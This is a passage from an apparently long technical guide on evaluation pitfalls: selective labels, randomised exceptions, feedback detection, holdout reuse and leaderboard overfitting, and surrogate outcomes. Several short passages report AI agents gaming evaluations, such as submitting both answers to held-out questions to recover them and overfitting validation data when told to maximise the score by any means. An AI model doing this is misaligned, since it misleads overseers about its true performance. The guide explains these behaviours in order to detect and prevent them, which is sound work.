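Retraining on those cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a very simple lending model that has two types of applicant, such as city and rural residents. Ten per cent of applicants live in the city, the rest live in rural areas, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which raises the predicted repayment of city applicants and lowers that of rural applicants by the same amount. If this number starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only city applicants,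 all of whom repay. Retraining on those loans raises the number to the highest value the model allows. Retraining on results for all applicants would have returned it to zero.

A real model would have more ways to fit the data, so this is a worst case. But making more loans under the same rule would never correct the error, because none would go to a rural applicant.

Ranking systems leave a similar gap in the data. If a system penalises poor posts, people see a poor post only when its predicted engagement is high enough to overcome the penalty. Cunningham notes that low quality and high engagement will then tend to go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts.

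### Letting chance overrule the system

A randomised exception is a case in which chance overrides the system's decision, so that evaluators can see the result of the alternative decision. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) describes an experiment in which First Macro Bank, a lender near Manila, built such exceptions into its credit-scoring software. The software rejected applicants who scored below 31 out of 100 and approved those who scored above 59. It approved those in between at random, with a probability of 60% for scores from 31 to 45 and 85% for scores from 46 to 59. Of the 1,601 applicants in this range, it approved 1,272. Loan officers saw the decision but not the score, and didn't know that chance played a part.

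People don't always get the treatment they were randomly assigned. In Manila, 351 of the approved applicants never got a loan, because they failed later checks or changed their minds, and five rejected applicants did get one. Karlan and Zinman analysed every applicant as part of the group the software had assigned. Comparing actual borrowers with everyone else would have brought back the differences that randomisation had removed.

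An earlier experiment, reported in Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), had a larger problem of this kind. Managers at a South African lender suspected that branch staff were too strict. After a loan officer rejected an applicant who was close to qualifying, a computer randomly assigned the application to be approved after all or to stay rejected. Officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and they made the loan in only 53% of the cases assigned to approval. These additional loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones. This supports the managers' suspicion about the applicants whom officers were willing to reconsider, but there is no repayment record for the other 47%.

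If some cases are more likely than others to get exceptions, analysts can correct for this with *inverse-probability weighting*. They weight each case whose result they see by one divided by its probability of approval. An approved applicant from Manila's 60% band would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.67 people, to account for similar applicants whom the software rejected.

Fraud screening shows why the weights matter. Suppose a payment company normally blocks every payment that its model rates as high or very high risk. It doesn't know how many were legitimate, because cardholders never report a blocked payment as fraud. It therefore starts letting a few through at random. The numbers in this example are invented.

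| Risk | Payments | Chance of approval | Approved | Fraudulent | Weight | Estimated fraud in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97,000 | 100% | 97,000 | 291 | 1 | 291 |
| High | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Very high | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 14 | 50 | 700 |

Of the 3,000 payments in the two riskier groups, an estimated 1,300 were fraudulent and 1,700, or 57%, were legitimate. Without weights, the company would have estimated the legitimate share at 146 out of 220, or 66%, because it let through more payments from the less risky of the two groups. The exceptions let through 74 fraudulent payments, but the company learned that its usual rule blocks more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones, and that it might do better to block only the very risky group.

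Large weights make an estimate less certain. Each of the 20 very risky payments stands for 50, so one more fraudulent payment among them would raise the estimated total by 50. The 95% confidence interval for the legitimate share is roughly 49% to 65%.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the fields where researchers have found selective labels. The US Internal Revenue Service selects most returns for audit because they look suspicious, so ordinary audits can't show how much tax goes unpaid on returns that look normal. The agency also audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program, with higher sampling rates for some kinds of taxpayer. It weights the results to estimate unpaid tax nationwide, and uses them to update the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. Auditors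 still miss some well-hidden income, and weighting the results can't correct for that.

Weighting also fails if the probability of approval is zero. The Manila experiment doesn't show how applicants who scored below 31 would have repaid. A lender that won't take any risk on these applicants can instead assume upper and lower limits on their likely repayment rate and train its model for the worst case within those limits. Valdrighi and colleagues found that this worked almost as well in their lending experiments as knowing how every applicant repaid, but it depends on limits the lender can justify.

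The notification service could use randomised exceptions to check its predictions, much as Instagram's engineers did when they sent or dropped notifications at random. A single notification can change whether someone visits today, but its effect on satisfaction 180 days later is too small to measure, so the owners still need a holdout group for that outcome.

### Detecting feedback with random noise

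A prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy et al., 2014) describes a search engine that uses clicks to predict whether a page is news. The engine features pages with a high prediction, so more people click on them, and the prediction rises again. A page's predictions would be similar from one day to the next even without this loop, so a correlation between them is not evidence of feedback.

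Their method is to add a small random amount, ν, to each prediction before the system uses it, and to check whether the next prediction changes in response. Nothing else in the system is related to ν, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is

γ = Cov(next prediction, ν)/Var(ν).

A value of 0.2 means that raising a prediction by 1 today raises the next one by 0.2. Engineers don't need to know how the feedback happens, which is useful when many models feed into one another.

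The standard error of this estimate is about σ/(*s*√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, *n* is the number of cases, and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the next prediction that the current one doesn't explain. If the notification service predicts 100,000 users' interest in sport, with σ = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the standard error is about 0.03, so feedback of 0.2 would be easy to detect. Halving the noise would disturb the service less, but the owners would need four times as many users for the same precision.

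Wager and colleagues tested an extended version of the method on a model from a working search engine. This version allows for feedback that is uneven or starts abruptly. They took about 100,000 records from the engine's logs, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the other half. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly.

Finding feedback doesn't show that it is harmful. A person who gets more sports alerts may discover a real interest in sport, or may just tap on whatever arrives. Small noise is also of little use for studying large changes, because it alters a decision only when the prediction is already close to the cutoff. Randomised exceptions are better for finding out what happens to cases far from the cutoff.

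### Is it fair to withhold a better service?

Most users in a holdout group never find out that they are in one. If a company believes a change is an improvement, withholding it from 78,000 people for a year seems to sacrifice their interests to everyone else's.

The usual reply is that the company doesn't yet know whether the change is an improvement. Facebook's one-month results pointed the wrong way, and the lending experiments show how hard it can be to guess who benefits. In Manila, approval for a loan at about 60% annual interest led to fewer paid employees in applicants' businesses and perhaps slightly lower well-being, but it made applicants better able to cope with risk. In South Africa, where the rate was 200%, the applicants the computer selected were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but they reported more depression and stress.

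This reply gets weaker as evidence accumulates. A company that has good reason to think a change prevents serious harm shouldn't withhold it to get a more precise estimate. Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give held-out users any change specifically aimed at preventing direct and immediate harm, provided it doesn't also increase engagement or revenue. Spotify says most organisations exempt bug fixes and legal requirements.

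Meta's *Integrity holdouts* (2026) sets a time limit instead. To measure what enforcement achieves, the company delays action on a small sample of posts that break its rules. The delay lasts no more than seven days and never applies to severe violations such as images of child exploitation. The seven-day limit protects users, but it would have been too short to reveal a reversal like the one in the minimal integrity holdout. Owners who adopt such a limit won't be able to measure the long-term effects of some protections.

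It also matters whether the experiment takes something away. The South African lender randomised only among people its staff had already rejected, so nobody lost a loan that the normal process would have granted. The notification service could likewise withhold only new rules, not features people already rely on.

Consent is harder to arrange. Neither lender told applicants that chance affected the decision, and telling people which group they are in could change how they behave. But a service can announce that it runs long comparisons and let people opt out. If analysts keep counting people who opt out in their original group, the comparison stays valid, though the measured effect will be somewhat diluted.

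## Why a held-out test set loses value with reuse

A held-out test set is data that engineers keep out of development and use only to score the finished system. Suppose engineers at the notification service are building a model to predict which users will visit in the following week. They set aside the records of 1,000 past users, build the model from everyone else's records, and count how many of the 1,000 it predicts correctly. The check takes minutes and doesn't require withholding notifications from any user, so the engineers will be tempted to run it on every version they try.

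### How results leak

The first score is trustworthy because nothing about those 1,000 users influenced the model. But suppose the engineers see 71%, add a feature, see 72% and keep the feature. The test set has now influenced the choice of model, even though nobody trained on it.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes this problem in a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. If the developer learns from held-out recordings that the program confuses two songs, adds a rhythmic feature to separate them and tests on the same recordings again, the second score is no longer independent evidence. The same happens when an AI agent reads the evaluation report and proposes the next change. Switching agents doesn't help if the new one starts from the improved program.

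Scores can also reveal test answers directly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes AI agents that submitted both possible answers to a held-out question and compared the scores to find out which was right. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 points, so anyone who sees exact scores could recover every answer in about 1,000 submissions.

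### The best of 1,000 useless candidates

No one has to cheat for the scores to mislead. Suppose the engineers score 1,000 candidate models on the 1,000 held-out users, and every candidate just guesses. Each gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8 users, or 1.58 percentage points.

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate should therefore score about

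50% + 3.24 × 1.58% ≈ 55.1%.

A single guesser has less than a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 55%, so the winner's score looks highly significant to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999 guessers. On new users, the winner would score about 50%. In live experiments, this kind of overstatement is called the winner's curse.

The best score achieved by luck alone rises slowly with the number of candidates. Combining the lucky candidates raises the score much more effectively. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with a simple attack. The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps every set that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of those sets on each item. The kept sets are right very slightly more often than chance on these particular items, and the vote combines their small advantages. The table gives approximate scores for a test of 1,000 items.

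| Random candidates scored | Best single candidate | Majority vote of those scoring 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every cell. Ordinary development often resembles the last column, because engineers keep each small change that seemed to help and ship them all together.

### How the error grows

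*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of what happens when earlier results on a data set determine what the analyst tries next. It began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

If the engineers fix all *k* candidates before they see any scores, a standard bound applies. With 95% probability, every score on *n* items is within

ε = √[ln(2*k*/0.05)/(2*n*)]

of the truth. For 1,000 candidates and 1,000 items, ε is 7.3 points. For a million candidates it is only 9.4 points, because the error depends on the logarithm of *k*.

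This bound fails when each candidate can depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's attack produces an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*), so a leaderboard that reports exact scores needs ten times as many items to keep that error constant over ten times as many submissions. If carefully designed noise is added to the reported scores, the number of items needed grows only like √*k*, which is the best any method can do in general.

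### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to get more use out of a test set by revealing less about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the engineers and the held-out data:

1. The owners choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as 20. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
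2. The engineers submit a candidate, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. It adds fresh noise to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two accuracies.
4. If the difference is within the noisy threshold, it returns the training accuracy.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out accuracy plus some noise, subtracts 1 from the budget and redraws the noise from step 1.
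6. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model predicts 72% of training users correctly and 71% of held-out users. The engineers receive the answer 72%, which they could have calculated themselves, so they learn only that the two sets roughly agree. The next model scores 80% on the training users and 70% on the held-out users. This time the engineers receive an answer such as 70.6%, and the budget falls to 19.

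The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one held-out record would barely change the probability of any answer. Because an engineer can't detect single records from the answers, they can't fit a model to those records' quirks. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal a large disagreement.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes that had no relationship to the yes-or-no label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a model. The model scored over 63% on both sets, although no model could truly do better than 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true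 accuracy. In a second test, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out records. Giving every question its own fresh test set would take about 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the theoretical settings for direct use, and the experiment suggests that much smaller sets can work. But an owner who uses the practical settings gives up the formal guarantee.

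### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler because a leaderboard only has to track the best score so far. The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

With a step of 1 point and a published best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.8% leaves the published best at 70%, while one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. A leaderboard that starts at 50% can change at most 50 times, however many submissions it receives, so submitters get little feedback to exploit. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error grows at most like ((log *k*)/*n*)^(1/3), which is much smaller than √(*k*/*n*) when *k* is large. Another version sets the step automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is better.

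Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. This shows that the Ladder doesn't distort the ranking in an honest contest. It is weak evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting, since hardly any had occurred in this contest.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in this protection that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. A participant with several accounts can also get feedback through each one, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

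A newer problem is that most AI benchmarks now report many scores at once, so different candidates can be the best under different weightings of the tasks. Suppose three candidates are tested on two tasks, and their error rates are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is the best under some weighting. When there are more ways to be the best, the benchmark has more occasions to release information about the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of test items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √*k* of the general case.

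Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to decide which of two existing models would answer each prompt, and a final submission took a majority vote of the rules that had looked good. If the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record, the final submission came first on the reused data in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% if the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The final submission never came first on held-out data. These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

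### What happened when researchers rebuilt famous tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about a decade. If the theory's worst case were typical, much of the reported progress would have been illusory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new versions of both test sets, following the original procedures.

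On new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better ones generally lost less. Each one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain on the new one of about 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

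Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop in accuracy to a shift in difficulty. They had asked paid workers which photographs showed a given object, and accuracy depended heavily on the share of workers who picked each image. Two of the new ImageNet sets, both correctly labelled, showed this. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the average share was 73%, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most readily recognised images, where the average was 93%.

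Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching of old and new images had been biased. After they remeasured the shares and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Reuse might account for some of the rest. The original study couldn't rule out a loss that affected every model equally, since such a loss wouldn't change the ranking.

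Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it scores submissions on a public set during a contest and on a private set at the end. The 2014 paper that launched the theory had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results across 120 competitions and found little sign of it, which suggests that the individual failures were real but not typical.

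### Why reuse often does less harm than it could

One explanation is that engineers mostly respond to clear improvements, so they behave as if a Ladder were in place. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight data sets. In one condition, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, a single bit per attempt. On all eight data sets, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores.

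Such sparse feedback also makes it possible to bound the error in the agent's scores. If an agent makes at most 50 attempts on a test set of 5,000 items and stops after seven improvements, then with 95% confidence its first score is within 2.4 points of its true value and its seventh is within 4.7. The actual gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

The winning strategies could also be described briefly. Bertran and colleagues had a second agent rebuild each model from the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The rebuilt model performed within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short cannot contain the peculiarities of thousands of test items.

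The researchers then gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. Rebuilding from a short summary failed at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64. Owners could use rebuilding to test their own systems, although it has been shown to work only against blatant exploitation.

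Another 2026 experiment with research agents, *AIRA_2*, kept a fixed evaluation set hidden from the agents during searches of up to 72 hours. Final models chosen by their score on that set placed about 4 percentile ranks lower than those chosen by their true test result. The researchers attribute this gap to noise rather than memorisation, but they expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

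### Where reuse still misleads

Small differences in test scores are the least reliable. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reviews one competition entry and finds that only the large design decisions held up on the private data. A public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of having the right sign. In a Kaggle contest that *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes, the model with the best public score among those compared, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private set. Another model had the best private score, 0.860, but ranked in the middle on public score, so choosing by public score would have discarded it.

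A test set is also at risk when it has few items and is scored many times. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) states that about 10,000 scores had been reported on one private set of 100 reasoning tasks by 2024. The organisers, ARC Prize, acknowledged the risk. For a system that solves half of such tasks on average, chance alone gives the score on 100 tasks a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

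Selection can inflate scores even if the questions are always new. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by letting visitors compare two anonymous answers to any prompt they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top one would score about two standard errors too high on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the top variant's lead would have been real. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they supported their argument with an experiment as well as simulations.

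### Three reasons a score falls on new data

A lower score on new data doesn't by itself mean that anyone overfitted.

| Cause | What went wrong | A sign that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting by selection | Engineers kept changes that happened to suit the old items | Heavily tuned versions lose more than others |
| Leakage into training data | The model learned from the test items or copies of them | Scores fall once engineers remove the copies and retrain |
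| Shift in difficulty | The new items are harder | Versions that predate the old test lose points too |

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) suggests that a much higher score on a public test than on a private one from the same field is a sign of an inflated result. This inference is safe only if the two tests are equally hard, which is easiest to ensure by randomly dividing one pool of items before anyone uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, publishes one part and keeps another secret. The first 13 models tested each scored within 0.16 points on the two parts, giving the organisers a baseline. If a later model scores several points higher on the public part, it has probably trained on the questions. *NitiBench+* also notes that when researchers privately rebuilt a public arithmetic test, several model families scored up to 13% lower on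 the new version.

Owners who can't divide their data this way can keep an old model as a reference. Suppose the notification service has a model built before the test set existed, which scores 74% on the old test and 70% on a new one. The current model scores 80% and 73%. Harder records explain roughly 4 of the 7 points it lost, and selection or leakage may explain the other 3. With only 1,000 records in each test, chance could also produce a 3-point difference, so the engineers would need several thousand.

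### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed set, opened once per claim | Engineers can't use the data to find faults | Tuning in response to its results | Copies of its records in the training data |
| Fresh data on a schedule | Collecting and labelling it; scores are harder to compare over time | Old leaks carrying forward | Luck among many candidates tested on one batch |
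| Limited queries | Slower development | Large searches and item-by-item probing | Slow leaks over months or through extra accounts |
| Coarse reporting | Small real gains go unnoticed | Chasing chance differences | Leaks through many separate criteria |

A sealed test set gives the strongest evidence for a single decision. About 8,000 records would measure an accuracy near 70% to within 1 percentage point. Meiklejohn argues that opening the set spoils it only as a test of the claim it informed and of later versions of the same system, so the engineers can still use the records for debugging or for an unrelated question.

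Storing test files in a separate folder is not enough to keep a test set sealed. In the song project, the same performance could appear in one pair of recordings used for training and in another used for testing. An integrity check passed because both numbers it compared came from the same contaminated calculation. To avoid similar leaks, the notification service should keep all of a person's accounts and weeks of data on one side of the split, and treat any threshold or summary computed from test records as part of the test set.

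Fresh data is the better choice where it's easy to collect. The service gets new records of weekly visits every week, so it has little reason to reuse last year's. Satisfaction scores take 180 days and a survey to collect, so limiting queries to the test set and reporting results coarsely are more attractive options for them. Every part of the report has to be coarse, though, including any list of failures. In the first study of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the list of failures given to the agents included the expected answers. The experimenters removed those answers for the second study and scored the final programs themselves on a frozen test set.

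It makes sense for most teams to use one open test set for daily work, report only clear improvements on it, and confirm each major release on a sealed set. If engineers use the sealed set to choose among ten finalists, they need another sealed set to measure how good the winner is.

### A clean test of the wrong thing

These precautions keep the search from biasing the score, but they don't change what the score measures. In Meiklejohn's project, a rule for detecting improvised passages in songs counted several minutes of composed music as improvisation. It would have made the same mistake on recordings that had never been used in the search.

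The hidden programming tests in Gozel's experiment could expose bad programs because they directly measured the intended outcome, whether the code worked. The notification service's sealed records contain visits rather than user satisfaction. If its engineers take alerts that hide the sender's name and test them on users who played no part in development, the alerts will do well again, because the new users are just as curious as the old ones. Every fresh sample would show the extra 0.2 visits a week, and the share of satisfied users would still fall from 60% to 58% six months later.

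## Estimating an outcome that has not arrived yet

If a lender adopts a new approval rule in January, some of the new loans will default by July and others will default later. To judge the rule in July, the lender has to decide how to count the loans still in good standing. If it records them all as repaid, it will undercount defaults.

### Incomplete outcomes

Suppose 10% of the lender's loans eventually default, and 60% of those defaults appear by month 6. The old rule's complete records show a 10% default rate. An equally good new rule shows 6% after six months, so it looks 40% better. Every later rule would get the same false advantage, and a loop that adopts whichever rule looks better would keep replacing rules without improving anything.

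The lender can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age. Of the old-rule loans, 6% had defaulted by month 6, the same as under the new rule. This comparison works only if defaults arrive equally fast under both rules. If the new rule selects borrowers who default later, so that only 40% of their defaults occur by month 6, its six-month default rate will be 4% against the old rule's 6%, even though both rules end at 10%.

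An equal-age comparison also leaves out any loan that is too young. Survival methods, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can include these loans. They estimate the risk of default in each period among the loans that reached it, then multiply together the chances of getting through each period. Say the lender has 1,000 loans that are six months old and 1,000 that are three months old. In their first three months, 50 of the 2,000 default, or 2.5%. Of the older loans, 980 get through that period, and 49 of them default in the next three months, or 5%. The chance of lasting six months is 0.975 × 0.95, or 92.6%, so about 7.4% default. Dividing all 99 defaults by all 2,000 loans would give a default rate of about 5%.

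The calculation assumes that the younger loans will behave as the older ones did, which is wrong if the lender has recently relaxed its standards. It also gives no estimate beyond month 6, the age of the oldest loans.

Models of delayed feedback go further by separating whether a default happens from when it happens. Let *p* be the probability that a loan ever defaults, and *F* the share of eventual defaults that appear by its current age. A loan that hasn't defaulted yet will still do so with probability

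*p*(1 − *F*)/(1 − *pF*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *F* = 0.6, this is about 4.3%. In a batch of 1,000 six-month-old loans, 60 have defaulted and the other 940 count as 0.043 of a default each, or 40 altogether, which gives the correct total of 100. But the lender has to take *F* from older loans. If the new rule slows defaults so that only 4% of loans have defaulted by month 6, the model will divide 4% by 0.6 and predict 6.7% instead of 10%.

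A system can also game the timing. If the loop scores rules by defaults in the first six months, a rule that lets borrowers start paying in month seven will look almost perfect.

Some of the notification service's users who will eventually delete the app have already done so by day 30, so the methods for loan defaults also apply here. No part of satisfaction after 180 days can be observed early, so the owners need to measure something else to estimate it sooner.

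### What makes an early measurement a surrogate

Medical researchers often called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well with the result they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires that

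λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time *t*, *S* is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this condition is. Researchers wanted to compare screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, because deaths take longer to appear. Their definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death. But broadening the definition makes it harder to meet a second requirement, that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

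Whether a measurement works as a surrogate depends on what is being compared. Prentice writes that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, visits might be a good surrogate when the notification service compares two times of day for sending the same alerts, but a bad one when it compares alerts with and without the sender's name.

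### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They use two sets of data. The experiment records who got the new version and what the early measurements were, but its late outcomes haven't arrived. Historical records contain early measurements and late outcomes, but needn't say who received which treatment. The calculation has three steps:

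1. Use the historical records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome *Y* from the early measurements *S* and people's characteristics before treatment, *X*. The prediction, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

If the index is linear and chance decides who gets the new version, this simplifies to

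τ̂ = γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …,

where each Δ is the experiment's effect on one early measurement and each γ is that measurement's coefficient in the historical model.

The result equals the effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. In the notation below, *W* is the version a person got, *S*(1) and *Y*(1) are the results the person would have with the new version, *S*(0) and *Y*(0) are the results with the old one, and *P* is the data set the person belongs to. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

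- **Unconfounded assignment:** *W* ⫫ (*S*(0), *S*(1), *Y*(0), *Y*(1)) | *X*, in the experiment. Among people with the same characteristics, those who got the new version would have fared no differently from the others under either version. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** *W* ⫫ *Y* | *S*, *X*, in the experiment. Among people with the same characteristics and early measurements, the version they got makes no difference to the late outcome.
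- **Comparability:** *P* ⫫ *Y* | *S*, *X*. People with the same characteristics and early measurements have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment as in the historical records.

The historical records also have to include people like those in the experiment, with similar early measurements. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to price discounts for subscribers. In that paper, surrogacy means that a discount affects later retention and revenue only through things the company has already measured, such as how much content people consume. A discount could violate this assumption if it led subscribers to wait for the next one.

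Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets alone can't reveal a violation of these assumptions. No one in either data set has both a known treatment and a known late outcome, so the owners need at least some completed experiments to check the assumptions. If the assignment is sound but the other assumptions fail, the calculation still gives the true effect on the index, but this may differ from the effect on the outcome.

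### A predicted gain and an actual loss

Suppose the notification service starts with retention, meaning that a user opens the app on day 180, because retention is easier to measure than satisfaction. The service uses its historical records to predict retention as 0.20 plus 0.05 for each weekly visit, so someone who visits three times a week has a predicted 35% chance of being retained. A new rule that hides sender names adds 0.4 visits a week, so the index predicts a gain of 0.4 × 5, or 2 percentage points.

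But people who visit because an alert hid a name are not much more likely to stay. Each of these visits is worth only 0.01, and the alerts drive away 1.5% of users.

| Part of the effect on retention | Index | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 more visits a week | +2.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Users the notifications drive away | Not included | −1.5 points |
| Total | +2.0 points | −1.1 points |

The 3.1-point error is a failure of surrogacy, because the version a person got still affects their expected retention after the owners know how often that person visited. If two users make the same number of visits this week, one under each rule, the user under the new rule has an average of 0.4 prompted visits among them. Each prompted visit is worth 4 points less than usual, which lowers that user's expected retention by 1.6 points. The annoying notifications lower it by another 1.5 points.

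A large experiment would make the wrong answer look certain. With 100,000 users under each rule and a standard deviation of 2 visits, the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 1.9 to 2.1 points, if we treat the historical coefficients as exact. An interval based on retention itself would be almost five times as wide. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the narrow intervals surrogate indices often produce don't account for errors from hidden confounding.

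Measuring more early outcomes can reduce the bias. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If the company learned the relationship from informative advertisements, it will overestimate the purchases from clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably help, because clickbait is less likely to increase it.

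The notification service could add muting to its index. Suppose people who mute the app are 30 percentage points less likely to return than others with the same number of visits, and the new rule leads another 5% of users to mute it. The index then subtracts 1.5 points and predicts a gain of 0.5 points. To correct the remaining error, the service would have to count prompted visits separately and give them their true value of 0.01. It can estimate that value only if its historical records include alerts that hid names. If earlier prompted visits came from replies that users wanted, its estimate will be too high.

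The owners can also ask how wrong surrogacy would have to be to change their decision. Let *c* be the largest difference in retention they think possible between the two versions among people with the same characteristics and early measurements. If comparability holds, Athey and colleagues show that the true effect lies within

*c* × E[ρ(*S*, *X*)(1 − ρ(*S*, *X*))/(ρ(*X*)(1 − ρ(*X*)))]

of the index estimate. Here ρ(*X*) is the probability that a person with characteristics *X* got the new version, and ρ(*S*, *X*) is the same probability once the early measurements are known too. When the new version barely shifts those measurements, as here, the factor after *c* is close to 1. A predicted gain of 2 points is then safe only if the owners can rule out a difference of 2 points or more. The method can't tell them whether they can.

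### The surrogate paradox

In the notification example, the new rule increases visits, and even prompted visits slightly increase retention, but the rule reduces retention overall. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Knowing the direction of a treatment's effect on the surrogate, and of the surrogate's effect on the outcome, therefore isn't enough to tell whether the treatment helps.

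*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a well-known medical case in which regulators approved a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug was associated with significantly more cardiac deaths.

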